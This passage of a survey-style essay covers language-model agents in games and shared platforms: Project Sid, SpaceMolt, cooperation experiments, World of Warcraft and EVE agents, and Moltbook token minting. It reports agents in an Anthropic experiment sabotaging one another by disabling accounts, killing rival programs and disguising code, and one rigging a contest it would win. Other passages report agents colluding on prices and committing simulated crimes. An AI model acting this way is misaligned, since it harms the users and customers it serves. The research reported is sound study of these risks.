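Abby's controller would decide whether to hand over the pickaxe or go exploring, and her reply to Bob would follow from that decision. A single call to the language model could also produce speech and action together, but Ahn and colleagues thought this would stop working once an agent also had to control its gaze, face and limbs.

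The first tests used agents working alone. Twenty-five agents started with nothing, too far apart to meet, and after 30 minutes they had collected an average of 17 different kinds of item. The best had 30 to 40, about as many as a player with some experience. In a four-hour run, 49 agents together found about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 items and then stopped finding new ones. These results depended on GPT-4o, the newest model tested, which stronger models have long since replaced.

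Groups of agents were harder to get working than single agents. Altera's post *What is Project Sid?* describes a queen who orders an iron pickaxe from managers, who pass the order on to workers. If one agent garbles the message, the group drifts further from the original goal. Altera also found that agents made faster technical progress when they talked less and stuck to their own goals, but these agents failed at tasks that required cooperation.

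### Jobs, taxes and a parody religion

In the experiment on jobs, Ahn and colleagues put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes. All had the same personality, goal of building an efficient community, and memories of where to find farmland, forest and ore. Every five to ten seconds, each agent chose a goal based partly on what the others were doing. Afterwards, GPT-4o read each agent's goals, five at a time, and gave the agent a job title.

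The village had farmers, miners, guards, engineers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept their jobs. Their actions matched their titles. Farmers gathered seeds, for example, and guards made fences. When the researchers removed the modules that kept track of other agents, the agents chose jobs similar to one another's and did not stay in them. Villages with a military goal had scouts and strategists, and villages with an artistic goal had curators and collectors.

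The prompts partly explain why the agents settled into specialized jobs. Each agent had to keep its current goal until it achieved it, which made jobs last. The military village's instructions included "strong defenses", so scouts were to be expected there. The job titles also depended on the labelling, and Ahn and colleagues noted that one agent labelled an engineer could equally have been labelled a farmer. But nobody told any particular agent to farm. Thirty agents with the same instructions divided the work among themselves, and the division disappeared when they could not follow what the others were doing. This is the project's best evidence that interaction between agents produced a group behavior.

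In the tax experiment, a law required 25 agents to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest. Every two minutes they received a signal to pay the tax. Three other agents campaigned either for or against taxes, and an election manager turned everyone's comments into proposals for a vote. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and the new law took effect halfway through.

Before the vote, the agents paid about 20% in tax. In one run with campaigners against taxes, the vote lowered the rate to 5–10%, and the agents then paid 9%. Payments rose when the campaigners favoured taxes. Ahn and colleagues ran each version four times and added two controls. When they kept the law fixed regardless of what the agents said, payments stayed the same. When they removed the social and goal modules, payments rose whether the campaigners opposed or favoured taxes.

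The controls show that the campaigners influenced the law and the law influenced payments. The researchers supplied the tax, the constitution and the voting procedure, so the results don't show that agents can invent taxation or democracy. The researchers had even written into an anti-tax campaigner's prompt that the rate "should be around 5-10%", the range the agents then adopted. There were also no police, so an agent that kept its goods faced no penalty. Language models are heavily trained to follow instructions, which may be enough to explain why the agents paid. More interestingly, in several runs the agent with the job of guard chose to stand by the chests while everyone else was away gathering resources, which the researchers hadn't planned.

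The largest experiment put 500 agents in and around six towns for two and a half hours. Twenty of them were priests prompted to convert others to Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose deity is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. An agent counted as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it had only said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion spread as priests and converts travelled to other towns.

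This measure overstates the religion's success. It would count an agent as a convert even if the agent said it wanted nothing to do with the Spaghetti Monster, and it never removed converts, so the total could only rise. The experiment was run only once, with no comparison. The run does show that a phrase could travel between towns through conversation. The researchers had planted the religion, but not the other fashions they tracked, such as environmental projects in one town and pranks in another. However, the prompts gave agents varied personalities, so these differences may simply reflect the mix of personalities each town started with.

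### SpaceMolt, a game for other people's agents

Altera ran and instructed every agent in Project Sid, but members of the public send their own agents to SpaceMolt, a text-based space game that opened in early 2026. Ian Langworth wrote in *SpaceMolt* that he had built the game with the coding agent Claude Code and had not read any of the 59,000 lines of server code. He wondered whether agents would form alliances and control trade routes, or whether language models' tendency to agree with everyone would keep the galaxy peaceful.

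In SpaceMolt, an owner tells an agent to read a page of instructions, register and start playing. The agent can send commands over a connection that stays open, through ordinary web requests, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to use outside tools. The game allows one action every ten seconds, or at most 8,640 a day, according to its website. A fast program therefore has little advantage over a slow one. People watch their agents and can coach them. The game's credits have no value outside it.

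Getting agents to play at all was difficult. The game called its passwords "tokens", and most models mistook them for a different kind of login and left out the username. Many agents also stopped playing after a while. Langworth's most reliable remedy was a small script that repeatedly sent the agent the same prompt. An agent that seems to play tirelessly may therefore keep going because of a script its owner wrote.

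SpaceMolt's developers published their first figures in *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* on 18 February 2026. The game had 1,663 registered players, and just over 370 were online at its peak. The players had made 30,940 trades, sent 38,398 chat messages and formed 31 factions. Groups of agents mined asteroid belts together, and some bought ore cheaply in one system to sell in another. Players had killed 158 computer-controlled pirates, and one agent, VoidBlade, had killed 119 of them. VoidBlade had also carried out all 12 attacks in which one player destroyed another's ship.

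By 20 March, more than 3,400 agents had registered and about 700 were online at any time. But SpaceMolt's developers acknowledged in *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026) that many of the accounts belonged to the same people. SpaceMolt advertises "no limits" on how many agents one person may run, so new identities are easy to create, and a faction of 50 agents could be one person's project. Many accounts also did very little. The February totals average fewer than seven jumps between star systems per account, and about one mission for every two accounts.

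The game's age is also uncertain. The February report dates the launch to 31 January, but the March post counts from 6 February. The report's 102,648 ten-second turns add up to about 12 days, which fits the later date. The "eighteen days" may therefore include a test period or a restart.

On the fourth day the developers audited the game's security and found 28 critical problems, including ways to exploit combat and faults in how the server handled simultaneous transactions. They found that agents, which don't need rest, quickly came across such errors. They also merged more than 60 commands into 11 tools, which cut the instructions an agent had to read by two thirds.

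Another fault was that, until 22 February, the map command returned only the first 100 of more than 500 star systems unless an agent asked for further pages, according to SpaceMolt's list of updates (2026). Agents that seemed to prefer familiar space may not have known that the other systems existed.

SpaceMolt's developers reported inflation after 2,300 agents had made 169,000 trades in six days on a new exchange. A simple explanation is that the game's shops buy basic materials at a minimum price, so agents that mine around the clock create new credits, as bots do in other MMOs. At the end of March the developers made heavily mined deposits stay empty for longer, which limits this income.

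The agents' religion attracted more attention. Gizmodo ran the headline *‘Players’ of an MMORPG for AI Agents Spontaneously Generated Their Own Religion*, though its article called the result "vaguely portentous word salad". But the developers described agents building a mythology around quest lines that the developers had planted.

By the middle of the year players had built their own space stations. SpaceMolt's *The site got a console* names two groups that built one each and a third that built about ten at once. A finished station doesn't show whether an agent decided to build it or its owner told it to. It is also unclear whether VoidBlade chose to be a pirate or its owner asked for one.

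The evidence from SpaceMolt is weak because nearly all of it comes from developers who want people to take an interest in their game, and because there is no second galaxy with different rules for comparison. It does show that hundreds of agents from different owners can keep using one market for months, but it is much weaker evidence of why they act as they do.

### Cooperation in larger groups

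Other researchers used simple games, which they could run thousands of times, instead of open worlds. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies, some for a selfish player and some for one who cared about the group. Each model then turned its strategies into code, which played the games.

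In one game, each of *n* players either keeps 1 point or contributes it to a fund. The game doubles the fund and divides it equally, so if *c* players contribute,

a player's points = 2*c* ÷ *n*, plus 1 for a player who kept the point.

If all four players in a group contribute, each gets 2. If one keeps the point, that player gets 2.5 and the others get 1.5. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 1. A player gets back half a point from their own contribution in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the incentive to keep the point grows with group size.

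Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users. Each user chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy others who earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is measured on a scale from 0%, the lowest total the players could get, to 100%, the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with a cooperative attitude, groups of 4 | Users with a cooperative attitude, groups of 64 |
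|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups do better partly because of luck. If half of all users are cooperative, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators, but a group of 64 almost never will. Groups made up entirely of cooperators do very well and attract imitators.

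These "agents" were fixed programs that could not talk, recognise each other or change their strategy when it failed. The results are therefore more a warning about large anonymous groups than a forecast for agents that can negotiate. The exact figures depended on how strongly users favoured higher earners, but the risk was greater in larger groups throughout.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent in a group of four more power than the others. The agents, all copies of the same model, shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. The money left after each round doubled, up to $120, so the agents could sustain the pool by taking $15 each and leaving $60. The pool collapsed if less than $12 remained.

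In one version, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same $30 limit. In another, a "king" chose last and had no limit, so if three peasants took $15 each, the king could take the remaining $75 and end the game. In a third, the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool.

Borah tested eleven models. In results for six of them, with five runs each, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 90% of runs among equals. This fell to 47% with a boss, 23% with a king and 13% with a king who could lie. The models differed greatly. As king, GPT-4o took an average of 30% of what the peasants had left each round, and the pool survived every time. GPT-4o-mini took 96%, and the pool lasted one round. When one agent had unlimited power, the others could do little to save the pool by being careful.

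### Sabotage and truces

Agents can also fight when nobody has asked them to compete. In the "turf war" experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. They had four hours, and the researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

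The agents soon acted as if the others were obstructing them on purpose, whichever of the tested models they ran on. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Griefers do similar things, but these agents were only trying to finish a job.

The outcome of the fight depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some, one agent had locked the others out first. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. In many of the truces, agents apologised in written notes, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to decide.

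Some Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. In one case, the agent working in the language Rust looked for a test that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win. The other two agents accepted the result and gave up their tasks, so a peaceful agreement still left two of the three users without what they had asked for.

### Rules that block and rules that punish

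In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested ways to stop agents from harming each other. They started from Emergence World, a simulated town where the company Emergence AI had run ten agents for 15 days under each of several models. The town had laws and a police station, but nothing happened to an agent that broke a law. In the run that used xAI's model Grok, all ten agents died within four days amid extreme violence.

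Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their own version of the town and used only Grok, as the hardest case. They ran it 79 times under various rules, for two or three simulated days each. Agents could work, vote and talk, and they had four commands for crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson.

Under the strictest rule, there were no crimes because the system refused all four commands. A run with a quota for each type of crime was more informative, because agents used up the quota for intimidation and then switched to punching. Similarly, RuneScape's restrictions on trade had to cover duels and the Wilderness, because players could otherwise have used those to get around the restrictions.

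Punishment worked less well. In one set of runs, victims had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and they reported only 43 of 267. The researchers then let agents report from anywhere and compared two kinds of proof. When reports depended on witnesses, 42% led to a conviction and there were 154 crimes. When reports relied on a signed record of every action, 92% led to a conviction and there were 118 crimes.

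In both cases, agents still gained more influence from crime than they lost on average. An act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence and a conviction took away 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even when proof was certain. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes to make intimidation a net loss.

Higher penalties might not have changed much, because one agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes in those runs and received 54 of the 57 punishments. It usually committed another crime within about an hour of game time. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a complaint as more conflict. Gold farmers give up when bans make farming unprofitable, but punishing an agent without changing its instructions may not affect what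 it does next. The other nine agents did commit fewer crimes under the signed record, 11 instead of 28, but their prompts also included a warning that proof was certain, which may have mattered as much as the record.

The last study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran a central system. When that organisation was honest, the system stopped all crime. When it cheated, its agents committed 71 crimes, none of the 42 complaints about them succeeded, and all 55 of its false accusations led to punishments. A shared record that each organisation checked for itself prevented all of this. The victims did not adapt to the cheating. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, and nobody proposed expelling a member of the dishonest organisation.

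Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the record system they tested, and the agents had no way to attack it. The study used only one model and three to five runs per condition, but the researchers registered their plans in advance and published every run, so others can check the results. Players of ordinary MMOs are in the same position as the victims in the last study, since the operator usually holds the only complete log.

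### Are these societies?

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argued that no group of agents yet qualifies as a society. By their definition, a society needs members with their own objectives, shared rules, the freedom to decide how to act, and enough members in lasting contact to produce patterns that no single member's behavior explains. Members may all have the same aim, such as making a profit, but each must pursue it on its own or its user's behalf. Project Sid's villagers chose their tasks to serve the village's common goal, so they appear not to meet the first requirement. SpaceMolt comes closer, with many owners, one set of rules and months of contact. But it is hard to tell how far SpaceMolt's owners steer their agents, a problem Lee, Bu and colleagues also saw in Moltbook, a social network for agents.

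A more basic objection is that the agents share their training. A language model has already been trained on text about villages, parliaments and the Flying Spaghetti Monster before its character enters the game. Ahn and colleagues accepted that their agents therefore could not show how democracy or money first arises. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another Anthropic experiment, agents that shared a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests in one run, and it accepted 117. Because such agents don't choose fully independently, agreement among 30 of them is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 30 people.

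Most of the runs were also too short for reputations, feuds or institutions to develop. Project Sid's villages lasted 20 minutes, while researchers watched Cobot, which they had trained in LambdaMOO, for five months. The agents didn't have anything of their own to lose, either. Unlike a banned player, who may lose years of work, an agent whose character dies can start again with the same prompt.

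Lee, Bu and colleagues replied to such doubts by arguing that a group of agents may be a poor model of human society and still be worth studying for itself, because agents that behave well alone can behave badly together. Anthropic's experiments on prices support this argument. Three to eight agents sold the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's public prices to the penny when they didn't. If agents did this in a real shop, customers would pay more, even if the agents had no stake in the money.

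On this view, shared training is part of what researchers need to study, because many people will send copies of the same few models into the same markets. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than those in its tests, because their instructions and histories will differ, but it still expects them to act more alike than people would.

Even if its agents flourish, SpaceMolt cannot show whether people would want to share a galaxy with them, because no people play it. In the older games, bots mattered mainly because they affected people, who found the monsters gone, the price of ore halved or the vote lost. An agent in SpaceMolt that finds an asteroid belt empty flies to another one, without getting bored, complaining to its friends or cancelling a subscription.

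## Language-model agents playing alongside people, 2025 and 2026

SpaceMolt's agents played in a galaxy with no human players. Agents can now also play commercial games made for people, but few tests have placed them among other players.

### World of Warcraft without the screen

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the orcs' starting zone in *World of Warcraft* in 40 minutes without dying, as Downing reported in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (2026). The model never saw the game's graphics. The open-source program agent-wow connected it to a private server running a copy of the game's 2010 version.

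That program could not fight, find its way or take quests. As 克雷西 explained in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* (2026), the developer gave the model a single prompt and left it to build what it needed:

1. The model followed 28 types of server message, covering such things as creatures' movements, combat and quests. A Python script kept reading them and updating a record of the surroundings.
2. It looked up each quest's requirements, and the positions of the characters involved, in the server's database.
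3. It had no tool for planning routes, so it wrote one in C++ that used the server's map of walkable ground.
4. More Python code ran the route planner and sent the server the commands to move.

Where a person would see a boar running towards them, the model received the boar's position, direction, speed and health.

The model also sold junk, switched to better weapons when it found them and learned new skills before entering the last cave. It took both of the cave's quests at once to save a trip. None of these tactics were in the prompt, and 克雷西 thought the model had worked them out from the quest data. But it may already have known them, since people have been writing guides to this zone since 2004.

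In a few places the map showed open ground where there should have been a wall, and the agent walked through. The developer called this exploiting a bug. The agent was only following its map, but on a public server anyone who saw it would probably have reported it for cheating.

The private server made the task easier, because players cannot open the database on Blizzard's own servers, though fan sites publish much of the same information. The developer compared the agent's research to a player spending hours on one of those sites. The task was also easier because the monsters in a starting zone are easy to beat. The developer next wants to see whether one agent can reach level 80 alone, and whether 25 agents can finish Icecrown Citadel at its harder setting, which took human groups months of preparation and practice.

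*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's agent of the same name, which sees only what a human player would see on the screen and responds with key presses and mouse movements. The agent is a small Gemini model that DeepMind trained further, mostly on recordings of people playing games such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. It can discuss its plans with the user and follow instructions that include pictures.

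The team also tested SIMA 2 in games it had not trained on, including 50 *Minecraft* tasks, each from 15 different starting positions. They concluded that it "substantially closes the gap with human performance" left by their earlier agent. SIMA 2 could also practise in an unfamiliar world while Gemini set the tasks and scored its attempts.

An agent of this kind works with existing games without any change to their code. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) presents this as an advantage for developers, but it would also help cheats. The game's operator would see an ordinary client receiving ordinary key presses, so it would have to detect the agent from how the character behaved.

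### What a model adds to a script

Using a large model to choose every move is expensive. It cost $571 for GPT-6 Astra to finish *Portal*, a single-player puzzle game, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. That is about $24 an hour, or 16 times the $1.50 an hour that better-paid Chinese gold farmers earned in the 2011 survey. The person who ran the test paid less because a $200 monthly subscription covered it.

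The run was also slow. Notebookcheck reported that the model made about 3,300 tool calls, averaging one every 26 seconds, and that the game froze while the model was processing, which an MMO cannot do for one player. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on game characters that use language models and found response times of 2.6 to 15 seconds. The people in Chen and colleagues' recordings sent about one command a second, so a person could act up to about 15 times while such a character prepared one response.

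Scripts have neither problem. Playerbots, an add-on for private *World of Warcraft* servers, can run up to 10,000 characters at once. *Playerbots & AI-Powered Game Characters*, a write-up by a long-time player who installed it, explains that each character follows a simple decision tree. It goes to its quest if it has one, talks to people in a town if it is near one, and attacks any enemies nearby. If each character cost as much per hour as the *Portal* run, 10,000 of them would cost about $240,000 an hour.

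A cheaper method is to have the model write a script that plays the game. GPT-6 Astra did part of its work in *World of Warcraft* this way. *RS-SDK*, an open-source project based on a copy of *RuneScape*, provides a bot-only server where people can try out such methods. Its leaderboard ranks bots by the level they reach and how little playing time they need to reach it. If a model writes a bot for $50 and the bot plays for 1,000 hours, the model's work costs 5 cents per hour of play.

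A gold farmer would therefore probably use a language model to program bots rather than to play the game. This could be especially useful after an update like the one that disabled iBot in 2011, because a model that can work out how a game functions from its network messages might repair a bot much faster than a person could. The game's operator would then get less benefit from each update.

Having the model choose the moves makes more sense when nobody knows the rules in advance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test on unfamiliar games, in which the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Its score depended heavily on the software around it, and rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when that software let it keep its earlier reasoning between requests. Even the cheaper of these two runs cost $19,000.

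A model can also respond to requests that no programmer foresaw, which matters when it plays with people, but it does not always use this flexibility well. The Tom's Hardware article *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour *Minecraft* test, then spent several hours growing potatoes after a monster blew it up.

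### One player among 1,800 bots

In June 2026, a Reddit user called Mr-Nilsson_85 presented a private *World of Warcraft* server with 1,800 bots and one human player. The bots completed quests, killed monsters, improved their equipment and chatted. Miranda (2026) reported in *Esta versión de World of Warcraft no tiene humanos* that the chat sometimes sounded like hundreds of people.

Scripts controlled everything the bots did in the game, although the headline called them AI agents. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote only what they said. Each bot had a set of topics and could respond to other bots and to the player. The chat had no connection to the rest of the game, so a player who asked a bot for help with a monster could get a friendly answer but no help. Project Sid's designers had tried to prevent a similar mismatch between what agents said and what they did.

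The player who wrote about Playerbots had a similar experience with an add-on that sends chat to a language model. Two bots began replying to each other in a loop, which the player had deliberately made more likely. When the player told them to stop arguing, one replied with a remark about practising stealth. The bots could obey fixed commands such as "attack my target", which work without a language model.

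Mr-Nilsson_85's server shows that making a convincing crowd of bots now takes little money or effort. Its creator started with a ready-made server package, had an AI write the code connecting it to DeepSeek, and edited the settings in Notepad. To save money, the script stopped requesting chat whenever no player was connected. Someone running a bot farm could use the same kind of chat to fool a game master.

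The server also shows that some people enjoy the company of bots. *The Lab* (0xVe1L, 2026) offers an app that sets up a similar server on a handheld console in a few clicks, with hundreds of bots and no typed commands. Unlike players who meet bots on a public server, its users choose to play among bots and can change the settings if they get tired of them.

But the server does not show that language-model agents can share a world with people. The model's output never determined whether a bot took a monster, kept a promise or undercut a seller. The server also had only one human player, so bots could not set people against each other or make an honest player fall behind the rest.

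### Teammates that take spoken orders

Game companies are testing agents that connect speech with action. From 17 June to 1 July 2026, people could play the shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds* in a team of two with an AI character called Ella. The underlying system, which the game's publisher KRAFTON calls PUBG Ally, understands spoken Chinese, English and Korean, according to the company's announcement in 蕃新聞's *《絕地求生》開啟「PUBG Ally」AI 夥伴測試，迎來 CPC 共同遊玩新時代！* (2026).

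The system separates quick actions from planning so that Ella can move and pick up equipment with very little delay. Ella bases decisions about strategy on the conversation and the state of the match. Its small language model runs on the player's own computer, which avoids a charge for every reply.

Many players were doubtful. On the day the trial opened, Allan (2026) reported in *'I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce'* that some were baffled and others expected it to be funny. These reactions reflect what people expected of Ella rather than how well it played.

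KRAFTON is also wary of making its bots too good. One of its research heads said that players dislike AI bots that play too well (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표*). The company was considering uses for Ally ranging from filling empty places to matching human skill. *Wpuścili boty między graczy. Wynik zaskoczył nawet badaczy* (Łysoń, 2026) draws on a study that put bots among *PUBG* players and similarly suggests that an opponent people can beat may be more valuable than a perfect one.

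An AI teammate can also make a game unfair, because it helps one player against others. If Ella were an excellent shot, players without Ella would be at a disadvantage. KRAFTON avoided this during the trial by giving Ella a separate mode.

Researchers have also run controlled studies, though mostly in small games with one person and one agent. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), 71 people played a cooking game in which two chefs work in the same kitchen at the same time. Each person played two games with each of four agents, in random order. As far as the players knew, the agents differed only in colour. After each game, players ranked the agents by how well they cooperated and by personal preference.

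This is a good way to find out which agent people prefer, but it cannot show whether they would rather play with another person, because a human partner was not an option. The top quarter of players with each agent also earned a small bonus, so some may have preferred whichever agent raised their score.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) used a design that does allow such comparisons. Sixteen people each built the same structure in *Minecraft* four times, in random order: alone, with each of two AI assistants, and with an expert human player. Participants did not know who or what was helping them. Only the participant could see the plan, so the helper had to work out what to build. The assistants were not chat models, and 16 people is a small sample, but a company could test a teammate like Ella the same way to learn whether it was better than a human stranger or no partner.

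In *Talking-to-Build* (2025), people typed instructions and a language model carried them out in *Minecraft*. The study tested a tool more than a companion, since the model had no character or goals of its own.

New software makes larger experiments possible. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of *Minecraft* that runs in a web browser, so volunteers can join without a complicated setup. After a session, they can watch a replay from the AI's point of view and ask GPT-4 questions about what the AI experienced. *EMIP* (Terao, Sagara and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that connects several people and several agents to one *Minecraft* world, where they can all talk at once and carry objects together. The paper gives examples of its use but does not compare groups with and without agents.

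None of these experiments resembles an MMO, where people and agents might compete for the same ore for months. People who enjoy an agent's help for an hour could still resent a thousand agents owned by someone else.

### How players judge bots

The anthropologist Petros Petridis studied how *World of Warcraft* players talk about bots and automation, drawing on forum posts, videos, earlier research and conversations in the game (Πετρίδης, 2026, *Αυτοματοποίηση, bots και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο παιχνίδι World of Warcraft*). Most of the bots were scripts for gathering gold and materials, but many of the arguments about them also apply to language-model agents.

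Between about 2005 and 2010, many Western players assumed that gold farmers were Chinese. They sent a suspect a private message and took silence or poor English as proof. They also called the human farmers bots because the farmers repeated the same actions without talking to anyone, but the game's design required anyone who gathered materials to do much the same.

In the 2010s, as software replaced most hired farmers, players came to fear mainly that machines would replace people. Some complained that they already seemed to be playing alone in a simulation. Players still send private messages to suspects, but now take silence as a sign that the character is a bot. They also look for characters that walk in perfectly straight lines, run into obstacles before going around them, or always heal at the same level of health.

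Language-model agents could pass many of these tests, but that would not remove the fear of replacement. It could make the fear worse, because players would have more reason to doubt everyone they met. Players who treated a character's silence as suspicious would still be accusing people who were shy or spoke another language.

Some players hunt bots. The best known, a YouTuber called Madskillzzhc, teaches others to find and kill them, and sometimes takes payment in gold. Madskillzzhc set up a website that ranks hunters by their kills and estimates how much time and money the bots' owners have lost. Hunters usually have to kill bots indirectly, because the game rarely lets players attack characters on their own side.

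Killing other players in this way could count as griefing. Madskillzzhc answers that a bot is not a player, so killing one is no different from killing the monsters the designers put in the game. This defence depends on identifying bots correctly. It would also be harder to apply to an agent that someone had asked to play for an hour, since that person would lose the progress.

Other players defend bots. Many online games reward people for logging in every day and deliberately slow their progress, so anyone who takes a break falls behind. People who build and sell bots often describe them as a way to resist these demands. One player told Petridis to live his life and let the bot live its own. Others enjoy learning to program or want to understand how the game works. People who sell bots by subscription also have a financial motive.

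Petridis did not measure how common these opinions are. People who make videos about killing bots presumably feel more strongly than most players. But the study helps explain why the same person might like bots on a private server and hate them on a public one. A bot that plays for its owner saves the owner time, but everyone else meets a character that isn't there to play with them.

### Agents in EVE

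Google DeepMind and Fenris Creations, the studio formerly called CCP, plan to bring agents into a world with people in stages. Moufarek and Bolton, who work at DeepMind, set out the plan in August 2026:

1. Agents first play in an offline copy of *EVE Online*, away from its customers.
2. They then enter *EVE Frontier*, where researchers can study people and agents together.
3. The companies will consider adding agents to *EVE Online* itself, and to the shooting game *EVE Vanguard*, only when the technology is mature.

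Hilmar Pétursson, the chief executive of Fenris, hopes to learn "how humans and AI can coexist in a virtual environment" before people face the same questions in real life. The researchers also want agents to keep learning without forgetting, remember events over long periods, plan weeks or years ahead, and negotiate or compete with many others.

Memory may be the hardest of these. Scarr (2026) pointed out in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test* that SIMA 2 has a fairly short memory because its makers wanted it to respond quickly. Alliances in *EVE Online* can last for years, so an agent that forgot a treaty from last month would be a poor ally.

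The offline copy protects players from early mistakes. If an agent finds a way to create endless money there, nobody loses anything, and the developers can fix the error before the next stage. But because no people play in the offline copy, the developers cannot learn from it whether players would accept agents.

*EVE Frontier* is a sensible place to find out, because its players can already program structures. They may also be more comfortable with automation than the average *EVE Online* player, so even if they approve, players of the older game might not. The companies will also know which agents they have added and can remove them, so the results would apply less to a game where thousands of outsiders bring their own agents, as farmers do with bots.

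An *EVE Online* player would have good reasons to object to the last stage. Thousands of people share a single universe, so a player who disliked agents could not move to a server without them. Even agents approved by the operator could strip the asteroids by mining around the clock, as bots did before the 2009 bans. Moufarek and Bolton themselves attribute the game's alliances and wars to human interaction, and a betrayal may mean less to a player who suspects the traitor was a program.

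Fenris already uses AI in a less controversial way. Its Aura Guidance system uses a Gemini model to give new players advice based on questions and answers from the game's help channel for beginners. This helps people without adding competitors, although newcomers who ask Aura may talk less with experienced players.

The plan describes in some detail what the agents should be able to do, but not how to measure whether people are better off with them. Fenris could admit agents to some star systems in *EVE Frontier* and keep them out of similar ones, then compare how much people earn and how often they return. Players would move between the two kinds of system, which would make the comparison less exact but would also show which kind they preferred.

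## Predictions from games checked against agents on other platforms

AI agents now post messages, write code and help to produce research papers on platforms that people built for each other. The fullest records from 2025 and 2026 come from three kinds of place: arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review; open-source software projects, which let outsiders propose changes to their code; and Moltbook, a forum for agents. The history of bots in games suggests five predictions about such places:

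1. Automated accounts arrive wherever actions earn money or standing. *Borne out.*
2. Their volume harms a shared resource even when each account obeys the rules. *Borne out.*
3. Ordinary users' demand keeps automation alive. *Borne out, on indirect evidence.*
4. Votes and reports fail when identities are cheap. *Untested.*
5. Operators police automation according to their revenue. *Untested.*

The events came before the predictions, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

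### A token mint on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and resembles the discussion site Reddit. Once an owner gives an agent Moltbook's instructions, the agent regularly fetches a checklist from the site and works through it, reading posts and perhaps writing one. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) noted that the site offered no reward for taking part. In their view, the agents posted because their instructions told them to.

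Outside developers soon added a way for agents to earn tokens. An agent could post a single line of code claiming, for example, 100 units of a token called CLAW. The developers' program read these posts and credited the tokens, which the agent's owner could move to a cryptocurrency wallet. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) collected 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first two months and found that 62.8% were transactions of this kind. About 110,000 agents, nearly two thirds of those that posted, did nothing else. On 9 February, the busiest day, transactions made up 96% of all posts.

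The minting looks a lot like gold farming because the work was repetitive, few of the accounts ever joined a conversation, and some belonged to larger operations. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) traced much of it to clusters of coordinated accounts and suggested that a small number of operators ran them. The rush did not last, and by March agents were posting about as many ordinary messages a day as transactions.

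Agents also went where they could earn standing. A paper on arXiv or an accepted change to a well-known program can help its author get a job. Some open-source projects also paid money. The project behind curl, a data-transfer program, paid people who reported security flaws but ended the scheme in 2026, according to Chiang's 2026 column *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*.

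These platforms made the news because of their heavy automated activity, so they cannot show whether agents have stayed away from other places that offer rewards. A lack of reward doesn't keep agents out. Moltbook's agents wrote more than 800,000 ordinary posts that earned no tokens, perhaps because their owners were curious.

### When reviewers run out of time

Outsiders propose a change to an open-source project by opening a pull request, which a maintainer reads and accepts or rejects. Apache DataFusion, a program for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* by Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers. One account had opened 12 requests in under three hours, and other accounts had each sent more than 500 to various projects.

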